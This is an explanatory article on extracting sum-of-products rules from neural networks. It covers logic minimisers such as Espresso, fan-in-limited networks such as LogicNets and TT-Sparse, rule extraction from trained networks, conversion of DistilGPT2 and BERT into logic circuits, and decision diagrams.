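Simple trimming stops at this list, and Expand and Irredundant can't shorten it either. Reduce then takes the products in order. The first covers rows 100 and 101, but the fourth also covers 101, so the first can shrink to 100. The second covers 010 and 110, but the third also covers 010, so the second can shrink to 110. The third and fourth can't shrink, because they are now the only products that cover 010 and 101.

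When Expand returns to the first product, it can enlarge row 100 either back to "a and not b" or to "a and not c". If it takes "a and not c", the product also covers 110, and Irredundant can delete the second product. This leaves three products, which is the minimum.

Espresso repeats this loop until the list stops getting shorter. It can set aside essential prime implicants at the start. A final step, Last Gasp, shrinks and enlarges the products more aggressively, in case the search has stopped at a list that is better than similar lists but not the best overall.

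Espresso produces a correct list with nothing superfluous in it, but it doesn't guarantee the fewest products or literals, or prove how close the list is to the minimum. Ghoukasian and Kratsios say that it often comes close to the results of exact minimisers that would take far too long. For an auditor who wants to read the rules, a list of 105 correct rules is about as useful as one of 100, so the hardness of finding the exact minimum is probably the least serious of the four obstacles. The missing guarantee matters more to someone who wants to claim that no shorter explanation exists, or to use the length of the list as a measure of how complicated a network is.

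### What faster minimisers can change

Espresso works with products instead of single rows, so it can handle functions of dozens of inputs if it starts from a short SoP. It also needs a second list covering the inputs where the function is false, which Expand uses to determine when to stop. One list can be far longer than the other, as with the function of ten pairs that takes ten rules for one verdict and 1,024 for the other. A trained network provides only weights, so the user usually has to start from the truth table instead of these lists. Ghoukasian and Kratsios gave Espresso complete tables with 20 and 21 inputs, and it did not finish within three hours.

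Exact minimisers reach their limits sooner, because they must find all the prime implicants, or at least represent them in compressed form, and then solve the covering problem exactly. How soon depends on the function. The covering stage is trivial for parity with 20 inputs, because every prime implicant is essential. But the 20-input function that is true when at least 7 inputs are on and at least 7 are off has 133 million prime implicants to choose from.

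Developers have responded with faster programs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios point to versions that use SAT solvers, which are programs built for problems such as 3SAT, a 2021 version of Espresso for graphics processors, and heuristics from the same year for what their developers call million-scale minimisation. Such programs may well make tables of 20 or 25 inputs routine. But when each new input doubles the work, a program that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more inputs, which raises the limit from 20 to 40, far short of 784.

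## The case for building networks from small truth tables

A whole network's truth table doubles in size with every added input, but the size of a single neuron's table depends only on its fan-in, the number of inputs it reads. Some researchers therefore regard exponential growth as a design choice and build networks in which no neuron reads more than k bits, so Quine-McCluskey never handles more than 2^k rows at a time. A network of 1,000 neurons with six inputs each has 64,000 rows to minimise, even if the network reads all 784 pixels of a black-and-white digit. Stacking layers can still make the output depend on every pixel, since four layers of six-input neurons can reach 6^4 = 1,296 inputs.

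### Small tables for fast chips

Hardware designers had a practical reason to limit fan-in. An FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture, consists largely of small lookup tables, typically with six input bits each. In *LogicNets*, Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose neurons map directly onto such tables. The neurons can have decimal weights and batch normalisation, because only the number of input and output bits affects the size of the table. A neuron with six input bits needs 320 bits to store its ten constants, while its truth table takes 64.

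A neuron with 32 input bits would need close to a hundred million six-input lookup tables, more than any FPGA has. LogicNets therefore connects each neuron to a few randomly chosen neurons in the layer before and limits their outputs to a few bits each, so that no neuron reads more than 15 bits. The trained tables were much simpler than the worst case. For one network that detects intrusions into computer networks, the worst-case formula gave 473,308 lookup tables, but the chip-design software reduced the logic to 3,586.

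Networks built from small truth tables were designed for speed, and the resulting circuits answer in under 15 nanoseconds. Their tables still grow exponentially with the number of input bits. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) points out that a LogicNets neuron reading F values of β bits each needs 2^(βF) rows. *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) warns that six bits per neuron are too few for complicated data.

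Truth Table Net, which Adrien Benamira, Thomas Peyrin and Bryan Hooi designed for formal verification, has a stricter limit. Its basic unit is a filter that slides along the input and reads at most nine bits at each position, so its truth table has at most 512 rows. The filter may contain a small network with real-valued weights, so it can compute functions that a single neuron cannot.

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to turn these filters into rules. In one example, a four-input filter is true only when its last input is on and the other three are off. On census data, it becomes "born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and did not go to university". Nobody is born in both countries, so the rows that combine the two are don't-cares, and the algorithm can drop "not born in the US". Each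 rule has a weight, and the weighted total decides the class.

A model built from small truth tables can still be large. On the Adult census data, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the larger version of the model had 288 rules with a total size of 22,896 and was 85.1% accurate. A smaller version had a total size of 673 and was 84.2% accurate. A rival method that adds up weighted rules reached 85.2% accuracy with a total size of only 23, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers a better trade-off.

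### How TT-Sparse learns its rules

TT-Sparse, which Soegeng and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, learns which inputs each node uses. It first turns the data into bits. A measurement such as cholesterol becomes four to six bits, each showing whether it exceeds a given cut-off, and a category such as the type of chest pain gets one bit per type.

Each node gives every bit a score and reads only the k bits with the highest scores. Such a choice is hard to train, because a small change in a score usually leaves the top k unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust it. When the training procedure works out its adjustments, it therefore replaces the hard choice with a soft one. A bit with score s gets the share

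σ(s/τ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The constant τ sets how sharp the choice is, and the procedure picks c so that the shares add up to exactly k. Suppose five bits have scores of −2.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.4 and 10, with k = 3 and τ = 1. Their shares are about 0.09, 0.55, 0.57, 0.79 and 1. The node computes its output from the last three bits only, but the second bit's share of 0.55 gives it a strong training signal, so it can overtake the third bit if it proves more useful.

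The node is an ordinary threshold function of its k bits. A final linear layer adds the weights of the nodes that output 1, along with weights for individual features. After the main training, the procedure removes connections with small weights and retrains the rest. It then writes out each node's truth table and minimises it with Quine-McCluskey. Combinations that never occur in the training data count as don't-cares, so the shortened rule is certain to match the trained node only on combinations that do occur.

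One of the resulting models estimates the risk of heart disease from six numbers:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Chest pain is not angina | −0.83 |
| Exercise brings on angina | +0.97 |
| The ST segment of the heart trace is flat | +1.13 |
| Rule 1 | +1.40 |
| Rule 2 | −1.03 |
| Constant | −1.04 |

Rule 1 is a sum of three products:

- cholesterol below 167.63 and ST depression of at least 3
- chest pain other than typical angina and ST depression of at least 3
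- chest pain that is neither typical nor atypical angina, and cholesterol below 167.63

Rule 2 has two products of two literals each. Soegeng and colleagues count the constant as a literal, which gives the model 15 in total. For a patient with exercise angina and a flat ST segment who meets none of the other conditions, the total is 0.97 + 1.13 − 1.04 = 1.06, which σ converts to a probability of 74%. If rule 1 also holds, the total rises to 2.46 and the probability to 92%.

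### How long the rules get

Across 28 data sets, the trained nodes were much simpler than the worst case for threshold functions.

| Inputs per node | Average products | Products with don't-cares | Average literals | Literals with don't-cares | Most products possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 3.02 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.74 | 5.57 | 3.40 | 6 |
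| 5 | 3.63 | 2.22 | 10.51 | 5.06 | 10 |
| 6 | 5.65 | 2.77 | 19.24 | 7.13 | 20 |

With six inputs, the don't-cares halve the average number of products, but the number of literals still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Without don't-cares, each added input multiplies the average number of literals by about 1.8. At that rate, a node with 15 inputs, the LogicNets limit, would average several thousand literals. The rules are short because k, the number of inputs per node, is small, and training does not remove the need to cap it.

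Threshold nodes can compute only 104 of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs. Soegeng and colleagues tested whether this matters by giving each node a hidden layer, which lets it compute all 256. The simpler nodes did better on 24 of 27 real data sets, so the restriction seems to help prevent overfitting on such data.

The cap must also apply during training. Soegeng and colleagues trained fully connected versions and pruned them afterwards until each node's table was small enough to minimise. On the heart data, the best model produced this way with standard pruning had 155 literals and was less accurate than TT-Sparse with 11. An unrestricted network spreads information over many connections, so removing most of them later destroys much of what it has learned.

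### Where TT-Sparse does well and badly

Soegeng and colleagues compare TT-Sparse with other rule learners and with TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data that offers no readable rules. They measure performance on yes-or-no tasks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Data set | Cases | TT-Sparse AUC | Literals | TabM AUC |
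|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 918 | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.821 | 14 | 0.796 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 |
| Covertype | 423,680 | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 |

On the two small medical data sets, TT-Sparse beats the black-box model with rules that fit on a page. On the income data it comes close, but needs 152 literals. On covertype, the forest-type data set, it is much less accurate than the black-box model even with 194 literals. Soegeng and colleagues themselves describe rule sets with more than 50 literals as unintelligible, and 20 of the 28 models exceed that limit.

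TT-Sparse had the best average rank among the rule learners on yes-or-no tasks and came first on all seven tasks with several classes. On tasks with a numeric output, an older method called RuleFit ranked slightly higher. TT-Sparse's worst result was on crime rates, where it explained 36% of the variation and RuleFit explained 65% with only 79 literals. On road accidents, NeuRules was slightly more accurate than TT-Sparse and used fewer literals (186 against 236).

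All three authors disclose that they are affiliated with Implicant, a company that deploys TT-Sparse commercially. They have published the code, so others can repeat the comparisons. Independent repetition would be useful because choices such as which version of each model to report can easily affect the trade-off between accuracy and length.

### Correcting errors a few inputs at a time

Ghoukasian and Kratsios keep the tables small in a different way. Their method, MACCHIATO (September 2026), learns a Boolean function from some rows of its truth table by running Espresso repeatedly on a few inputs at a time. It starts from the answer "always no" and repeats these steps up to a set number of times, 20 in the experiments:

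1. Mark the training rows on which the current answer is wrong.
2. Estimate each input's influence, meaning how often flipping that input alone changes whether the answer is wrong. The estimate uses pairs of training rows that differ only in that input.
3. Keep at most K inputs, those with the most influence.
4. Group the training rows by their values on these inputs and label each group right or wrong by majority. Ties and empty groups are don't-cares.
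5. Run Espresso on this small table to get a short SoP that describes the errors.
6. Reverse the current answer wherever this SoP is true.

The last step is an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose the target is "(a and b) or (c and d)", all 16 rows are available and K = 2. All four inputs have equal influence, so the method takes the first two. In most rows where a and b are both on, "always no" is wrong, so the first correction is "a and b". The remaining errors depend mainly on c and d, and the second correction is "c and d". The result is

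(a and b) XOR (c and d).

This is right on 15 rows and wrong on the one where all four inputs are on, because the second correction reverses a correct answer. No later stage can repair this error, since three correct rows in the same group outnumber it whichever two inputs the method picks.

Once it has the corrections, MACCHIATO compiles them into a neural network whose neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If s is the number of true inputs among r, then ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r) computes their AND, and ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) computes their OR. A similar formula handles XOR. The compiled network has five layers after the input and matches the logic on every Boolean input, though further training can break the match. This reverses the usual order, since the rules come first and the network is built from them.

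### How MACCHIATO compares with Espresso and ordinary training

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested the method on random functions that depend on only some of the inputs. They compared it with a single run of Espresso on all the inputs and with a ReLU network of the same depth and width trained in the usual way. Six of their eleven set-ups show the range of results:

| Inputs (relevant) | Training rows | K | MACCHIATO | Espresso directly | Trained network |
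|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (8) | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% in 0.2 s | 83.9% in 1.5 s | 72.7% |
| 20 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 76.3% in 1.8 s | 100% in 67 s | 99.8% |
| 23 (8) | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% in 1.1 s | 100% in 578 s | 93.2% |
| 20 (15) | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% in 26 s | 57.1% in 1,110 s | 57.7% |
| 20 (8) | All 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% in 831 s | Unfinished after 3 hours | 100% |
| 21 (10) | All 2,097,152 | 8 | 90.4% in 1,570 s | Unfinished after 3 hours | 100% |

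MACCHIATO is usually much faster than direct Espresso on larger problems, and clearly outperforms it in the first row, where K equals the number of relevant inputs. With a smaller K, it often loses a lot of accuracy. It also does worse when data is scarce. For example, 4,000 random rows over 23 inputs should contain only about one pair per input that differs in that input alone, which is far too few to estimate the input's influence.

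The last two rows show that MACCHIATO can finish where this version of Espresso cannot, but they are a weak argument for using MACCHIATO. The ordinary network learned the 20-input function perfectly in eight seconds. A complete table also shows which inputs are relevant, because flipping an irrelevant input never changes the output. Since only 8 inputs are relevant, one could discard the other 12 and minimise a 256-row table exactly.

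A theorem bounds the method's error under several assumptions. The influence estimates must be accurate at every stage, with a clear gap between the inputs to keep and those to drop. Each stage must use fresh data, although the practical version reuses the same rows. The errors at every stage must depend on at most K inputs. Since the method's first answer is "always no", the errors at the first stage are the target function itself. The guarantee therefore covers only functions of at most K inputs, which a single small table could hold. A more general theorem allows the selected inputs to miss part of the pattern, but its bound includes the resulting error.

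### Networks that are already a sum of products

Another approach builds the network as a sum of products from the start, so it needs no truth table. In *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021) make each hidden neuron compute one product and the output neuron compute the OR of these products. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts the sum of its positive weights and adds 1. With weights 2 and −3, the total is 2x1 − 3x2 − 1. The neuron fires only when this total is exactly 1, which happens only when x1 is on and x2 is off. The signs of the weights therefore give the neuron's rule, "x1 and not x2".

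*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) uses the same form but replaces gradual training with an optimiser. The user fixes the number of products in advance. A yes-or-no variable records whether each literal belongs to each product, and the solver minimises the number of misclassified training cases plus a small penalty per literal. The method averaged 98.97% accuracy on nine standard data sets, and none of the four rival methods did better on any of them.

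Their main limitation is scale. On the Adult census data, with more than 48,000 people and 130 binary features, the solver was 76.07% accurate after 15 minutes, the same as predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. After two hours it reached 80.28%. Starting from the rules of RIPPER, a fast method from 1995, it reached 85.17% in the same time, and 85.52% when Pammer and colleagues also removed 70% of the connections that RIPPER had not used. The solver improved on RIPPER's accuracy by about one percentage point.

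Fixing the number of products keeps the model short but limits what it can express. A model with 20 products cannot compute "at least 13 of these 25 inputs are true", which needs over five million products. If the best classifier for a task is such a vote, a short SoP can only approximate it.

*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) limits fan-in without fixing the connections or the number of rules. The method holds the sum of each neuron's squared weights constant and requires the neuron's weighted input sum to stay well away from the threshold on all the training data. Both conditions can hold only if a few inputs carry most of the weight. At one setting, a neuron whose training data include every combination of its relevant inputs must be equivalent to one with at most three inputs. It then either copies a bit or computes a small gate such as AND, OR or a majority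 of three. With 256 training examples from a five-layer circuit of such gates on 32 bits, the method's test accuracy rose towards 100%, while an ordinary network's levelled off well below that.

### Joining the parts can bring the exponent back

In TT-Sparse and MACCHIATO, each part is a short SoP but the model as a whole is not. In an ordinary SoP, one true product is enough to make the answer "yes". A true rule in TT-Sparse only adds to or subtracts from a score, and a true rule in MACCHIATO reverses whatever answer the other corrections give.

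The heart model shows how long a single list can get. Suppose it answers "yes" when its total is above zero. Five conditions favour "yes". Three raise the score when true, and the other two are the absence of conditions that lower it. Nine of the ten possible sets of three are enough for a "yes", and no set of two is. Writing out rule 1 and the negation of rule 2 in each of the nine sets gives 54 products, some of which contradict themselves or repeat others, compared with five terms and a constant in the original model.

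The minimal SoP grows much faster with larger votes. Suppose 25 nodes each compute the AND of two inputs of their own, and the model outputs "yes" when at least 13 nodes are true. Each node has a four-row table and one product, but the minimal SoP for the whole model has 5,200,300 products of 26 literals each.

XOR has the same effect. The two corrections "a and b" and "c and d" have four literals between them, but their XOR needs four products of three literals:

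- a and b and not c
- a and b and not d
- c and d and not a
- c and d and not b

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prefer XOR to a majority vote because "or" in everyday English often means "one or the other but not both", as in "coffee or tea". Psychologists have also found that people check "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than "all" or "some". But an XOR of 20 corrections means "an odd number of these are true", which is no more natural than a majority. If each correction is a single literal, the XOR is the parity function, which needs 524,288 products in sum-of-products form.

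There is no need to multiply these models out, and doing so would usually make them harder to read. A doctor can add up six numbers more easily than search through dozens of products. The list of products does make some questions easy to answer, such as whether a model ever approves someone with a missed payment. Without it, one can still answer such questions for a model with five terms by trying the combinations. With many terms this can become intractable, even if every node reads only three inputs. Liu and colleagues use such a network to prove that it is hard to tell whether a network ever outputs 1. Shi and colleagues similarly note that each of their circuits for single neurons is easy to analyse, but the circuit made by connecting them may not be.

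All these methods also produce new classifiers. If a bank already uses a network to screen loans, training TT-Sparse on the same records produces a second model, whose rules need not describe how the first one classifies applicants. The bank would have to replace the old network to benefit from the new rules. Replacing it would not reduce accuracy on data like the heart records, but it would lower the AUC from 0.980 to 0.855 on data like covertype.

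## The case for approximate rules fitted to a trained network part by part

A bank that wants to understand a network it already runs has to work with that network's neurons, each of which may have hundreds of inputs. Complete truth tables for such neurons are too large to fill in. Supporters of approximate rules argue that most of a complete table would be wasted anyway, because a rule only has to match the network on inputs that occur. Almost all possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels, for example, are random speckle that no one will ever ask a network to classify.

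Li and colleagues give another reason to expect short rules. Many signals inside a trained network switch on and off together, so real data produce only a small share of the possible combinations. Signals that always switch together carry one bit between them, so a minimiser can treat them as one input.

### Truth tables with only the observed rows

An observed truth table specifies a neuron's output only for the input combinations that occur in a sample of data. To build one, researchers run the sample through the trained network and record the neuron's inputs and output each time. The rows with output 1 form the ON set and those with output 0 form the OFF set. The extracted SoP must be true on the ON set and false on the OFF set, but can be either on the remaining rows, which are called don't-cares.

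The data limits the size of this table, however many inputs the neuron has. A neuron with 100 inputs has a full truth table of about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, but if it runs once per image, 60,000 images produce at most 60,000 observed rows.

The loan-screening neuron approves an applicant when at least two of A, B and not C hold. Suppose the bank's records contain only four kinds of applicant: 100 and 110, which the neuron approves, and 001 and 011, which it turns down. The one-literal rule "A", meaning "approve anyone with an income", fits all four rows, whereas the exact SoP has six literals. The rule "not C", meaning "approve anyone without a missed payment", fits them equally well, but the two rules disagree on all four rows missing from the records.

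A row missing from a sample may still occur later, and its output may matter, unlike the rows Karnaugh marks as don't-cares. Mereani and Howe leave no such gaps in their sampled tables because they use a vote to give every row an output.

### NullaNet and cheaper hardware

*NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018) introduced observed tables to make networks run more efficiently, not to explain them. Fetching a number from a computer's main memory can take 300 to 600 times as much energy as a multiplication, and a neuron built from logic gates has no weights to fetch.

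Their networks have binary activations but weights of any size. After training, the researchers run the training images through the network, build an observed table for each neuron in the middle layers, and minimise each table. They then look for logic that several neurons can share. The first layer, which reads greyscale pixels, and the last, which computes class scores, still use ordinary arithmetic.

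| Network for MNIST digits | Ordinary activations | Binary activations | Middle layers as logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 100 neurons | 98.27% | 96.89% | 97.01% |
| Two convolutional layers | 99.00% | 98.21% | 97.92% |

In both networks, binarising the activations changed the accuracy more than ignoring the unseen rows did. These figures don't measure how many images changed class, because new errors can cancel corrected ones.

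The logic is also long. In the first network, 200 neurons take up 112,173 of the chip's small logic blocks, or about 560 per neuron, which is practical for a chip but too much for a person to read through.

### How a minimiser fills in the missing rows

According to Nazemi and colleagues, accuracy falls only slightly because minimisers typically give an unseen row, which they treat as a don't-care, the same output as the observed rows it most resembles. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) also suggests that minimisation can help logic generalise, because removing n variables from a product multiplies the number of rows it covers by 2^n. A product that starts as one observed row with 100 literals and ends with 10 covers 2^90 rows, nearly all of them unseen.

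In *ReducedLUT*, Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024) took trained networks made of tables with 12 to 14 input bits and compared two ways of filling the rows that never arose in training. When a compression program chose the values, the networks needed up to 39% fewer of the chip's lookup tables, and test accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. Random values lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 0.34 points.

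Even random values did little harm, probably because the training data had covered most of the rows that the test data used. A 12-bit table has only 4,096 rows, and the networks trained on 60,000 digits or 800,000 particle jets. This doesn't hold for a neuron with 100 inputs, since a new image can easily produce a combination of inputs that no training image produced.

*Logic Synthesis Meets Machine Learning* (Rai, Neto and colleagues, 2020) treats filling in a partial truth table as a learning problem. It reports on a contest in which ten teams built circuits from examples of 100 Boolean functions, including arithmetic circuits, parity and image classification. For each function, the teams received 6,400 rows for training and 6,400 for validation, and the organisers scored the circuits on another 6,400 hidden rows. No technique was best for every function, and most teams, including the winners,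 combined several. Minimising an SoP is therefore only one reasonable way to guess the missing rows.

### Rules that slide across an image

In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) used observed inputs and outputs to explain image classifiers. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the image and applies the same test at every position. The paper's rules describe pixels by their place in the filter's window, for example "the top-left pixel is on and the one below it is off", so the size of a rule depends on the filter, not the image.

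In the main experiments, each filter covers 2 × 2 positions. A first-layer filter takes four bits of a black-and-white image as input, whether the image has 784 pixels or a million. A second-layer filter takes 32 bits, the outputs of eight first-layer filters at each of the four positions.

For each filter, a stochastic local search looks for an SoP with a preset number of products, here 40. It starts with a random formula and then repeats these steps:

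1. Pick a random training case that the formula gets wrong.
2. If the answer should be true, choose a product and remove one or more of its literals, so that it covers more cases.
3. If the answer should be false, choose a product that is wrongly true and add a literal to it.
4. Keep the new formula as the best so far if it makes fewer errors on separate validation data.

The search can stay within the limit on products by stopping with errors remaining. The second layer's rules take their inputs from the first layer's rules rather than from the original first layer, so they can compensate for some of the earlier errors.

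Burkhardt and colleagues compared this with training the same rule learner on only the images and the network's final answers. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each task was a yes-or-no question about one class, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The table gives the percentage of test images on which the rules agreed with the network.

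| Data set | Local search, by layer | Local search, whole network | Decision trees, by layer | Decision tree, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 86% | 95% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93% | 88% | 95% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 68% | 83% | 67% |

Working layer by layer gave better agreement in every case, with the largest gain for decision trees on the photographs. But local search's 73% agreement on CIFAR-10 is not impressive, since a coin toss would agree about half the time.

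Someone who only wants a readable classifier can sometimes skip the network and train a decision tree directly on the correct labels. On the digits, such a tree was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the network and 90% for the layer-by-layer trees.

The small filters limit the length of the rules, but the rules can still be long. A four-bit filter never needs more than eight products, and Quine-McCluskey could minimise its 16-row table exactly. A rule with 40 products for a 32-bit filter can have up to 1,280 literals. The final layer reads outputs from across the whole image, so the filter size doesn't limit the length of its rules.

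Allowing more than five products did not improve accuracy further, but longer lists made better pictures. To make them, Burkhardt and colleagues used a filter as large as the image. They drew each product with white for pixels that must be on and black for pixels that must be off, then added the drawings together. With many products, the result resembles a typical digit or boot. It gives a rough idea of what the rules detect, but a reader can't recover the individual rules from it. The researchers acknowledge that the formulas they get on real-world data are large for people to inspect.

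### Turning a language model into logic

In November 2026, Li and colleagues converted two complete language models, DistilGPT2 and BERT-base, into logic circuits. DistilGPT2 has 82 million parameters in six blocks, and BERT-base has 109 million in twelve. The task was to sort tweets into four emotions, with 3,257 tweets for training and 1,421 for testing.

Language models split text into tokens, words or pieces of words. In each block, an operation called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. The model multiplies the token's query, a list of numbers, by each other token's key, and tokens with higher results influence it more. Each block does this in twelve parallel units called heads. Earlier conversions to logic could tabulate the product of a signal and a fixed weight, but queries and keys are both signals that change with the text.

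Li and colleagues replace these lists of numbers with short codes. Each token is in one of a limited number of states, and the query and key codes depend on this state. The circuit works with predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "head 0 selects a token in state a". The method treats three kinds of table differently:

- Tables that produce the codes, or give a score for a pair of codes, have a few hundred entries per head. Li and colleagues minimise them exactly, by the Quine-McCluskey method.
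- Counting how many selected tokens are in a given state is a fixed function of a whole row of tokens. As an SoP it could be enormous, like a k-of-n neuron, so the circuit uses a standard small counter instead.
- A token's next state depends on its present state and many counts. This table is too wide to fill in, so the method uses the observed rows. It keeps only rules that the data support beyond the noise, and it prefers short ones.

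The circuit can select tokens by order, where a head selects every token whose score is close to the highest, or by a learned rule based on the tokens' codes and positions. After the last block, each true predicate adds or subtracts a whole number of votes for each emotion, and the circuit predicts the emotion with the highest total.

### Replacing the network from the output down

Li and colleagues convert the network one block at a time, starting with the last. After turning a block into logic, they freeze it and retrain the blocks below to work with it, then convert the next block down. Since the logic above is already fixed, they know which distinctions it uses and can discard the others.

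They also prove that the circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its parts. DistilGPT2 has six blocks and a final vote, so if each of these seven parts fails on 4% of tweets, the whole circuit is wrong on at most 28%. The error rate reaches 28% only if the parts all fail on different tweets and every failure changes the answer.

Li and colleagues fit the circuit only to training tweets that the original model classified correctly (3,032 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT), so that a small circuit wouldn't use its limited capacity to copy mistakes. For comparison, they trained a bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word piece and ignores word order. The circuit results are averages over three conversions.

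| Model | DistilGPT2 accuracy | Agreement with DistilGPT2 | BERT accuracy | Agreement with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit, order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

With order selection, both circuits beat the bag of words, though DistilGPT2's by only 2.5 points. Rule selection makes every step before the vote a rule, which may appeal most to an auditor, but neither circuit is then more accurate than adding up word weights.

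Partial conversion works much better. In one run with order selection, replacing one to three blocks of DistilGPT2 raised its accuracy slightly, to between 75.2% and 75.7%, but the partly converted model gave the same answer as the original on only 82% to 91% of tweets.

### Reading the circuit's decision on one tweet

Li and colleagues trace the decision on the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", which ends with a loudly crying face. The DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection correctly classifies it as sadness, 1,909 votes ahead of joy. In all, 73 predicates are true, and these three count most:

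| Predicate | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state a | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state b | +94 | −53 |
| Head 8 selects a token in state a | +82 | −58 |

The token in state a is part of the emoji. A rule in the block below put it there because five conditions held:

- Head 8 selects a token in state c.
- Head 11 selects a token in state c.
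- Head 10 selects a token in state d.
- At least one head selects a token with code x.
- Head 4 selects no token in state e.

Here heads 8 and 11 select "cry", which shares its state with "miss" and fragments of "depression" and "anxiety". The token in state d is the emoji itself, and the token with code x is "exhausted". The decision therefore depends partly on a crying face alongside words of distress.

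This explanation is far more specific than a matrix of weights, but it is incomplete. The three predicates account for only about a quarter of the lead for sadness (471 of 1,909 votes), and the explanation omits the rules in lower blocks that determine how "cry" reached state c. Labelling that state "distress" would be an interpretation of the words found in it. A bag of words would probably also get this tweet right, since "cry" and "exhausted" both suggest sadness.

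### A replacement, not an account of the original

A company could run the circuit instead of DistilGPT2 and audit its decisions, because the circuit's rules would determine every one. The circuit is about eight percentage points less accurate than the original. Li and colleagues also exported one circuit as a hardware description, which gave the same token states and classes as the circuit on all 1,421 test tweets. They estimate that it would classify a tweet in one to two microseconds on a suitable chip, while the original takes about one to three milliseconds on a graphics processor.

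The circuit is a much weaker account of the original DistilGPT2. It disagrees with the model on 30.5% of the test tweets (about 433), compared with 34.7% for the bag of words, which has none of the model's internal structure. The circuit's advantage is clearer on 2,000 tweets from other tasks, where it agrees with DistilGPT2 on 62.1% and the bag of words on 42.8%. The circuit has evidently captured something about the model beyond individual words, but not enough for an auditor to rely on it.

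Retraining also weakens the link to the original network. By the time Li and colleagues convert the first block, it has adapted to five blocks of logic and is no longer the original DistilGPT2 block. Even where the circuit and the original agree on a tweet, they may reach the answer differently. Leaving out the original's mistakes doesn't explain the low agreement, which fell from 69.2% to 67.9% in one run that included them.

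Logic can reproduce a language model much more faithfully if nobody needs to understand the logic. Li and colleagues minimised the logic for multiplying two 8-bit numbers exactly, obtaining 240 products with 1,222 literals. When they used it for all the attention products in the 8-bit version of BERT, the model's predictions stayed the same on every validation and test tweet. But these rules only describe multiplication, so they don't explain how BERT recognises sadness.

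One reason Wurm gives for formally checking extracted rules against the network is that many extraction methods rely on randomness and over-approximation. The DistilGPT2 circuit disagrees with the original on hundreds of test tweets, so no formal check is needed to show that the two differ.

### How much there is to read

The DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection takes up 47.9 megabits, about a fourteenth of the original's size. Nearly all of this, 47.5 megabits, is an input table that lists the starting state and codes of every token at every position. There is therefore less logic to read than the total size suggests, but it is still very long.

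| Part of the DistilGPT2 circuit | Literals with order selection | Literals with rule selection |
|---|---|---|
| Tables that produce the codes | 117,585 | 117,252 |
| Score tables | 110,848 | None |
| Rules for selecting tokens | None | 757 |
| Rules for the next state | 12,006 | 6,163 |
| Total | 240,439 | 124,172 |

At one literal per second, reading the order-selection logic would take almost three days without a break. The rules for the next state, which are the most informative part, would take more than three hours. They contain 240 times the 50 literals above which Soegeng and colleagues call a rule set unintelligible. The final vote can draw on 2,475 predicates. A single decision involves far fewer, but even a tweet of five words and an emoji made 73 true.

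## The case for decision diagrams and single-decision explanations

The DistilGPT2 circuit only approximates the original model, yet it still contains about 240,000 literals. Other researchers use exact methods that don't produce a sum of products. One method converts the network into a decision diagram, which a program can use to answer questions about the classifier. Another gives an exact reason for one decision at a time, without describing the whole classifier.

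### How a decision diagram works

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a flow chart for a Boolean function. Each node tests one input and has two exits, one for 1 and one for 0, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". All paths test the inputs in the same order, and parts that would be identical appear only once. The loan-screening neuron, which approves when at least two of A, B and not C hold, has an OBDD with four nodes:

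| Node | Test | If 1 | If 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (income) | Node 2 | Node 3 |
| 2 | B (home) | Yes | Node 4 |
| 3 | B (home) | Node 4 | No |
| 4 | C (missed payment) | No | Yes |

Nodes 2 and 3 both lead to node 4 because the decision depends on the same remaining fact whether someone has only an income or only a home.

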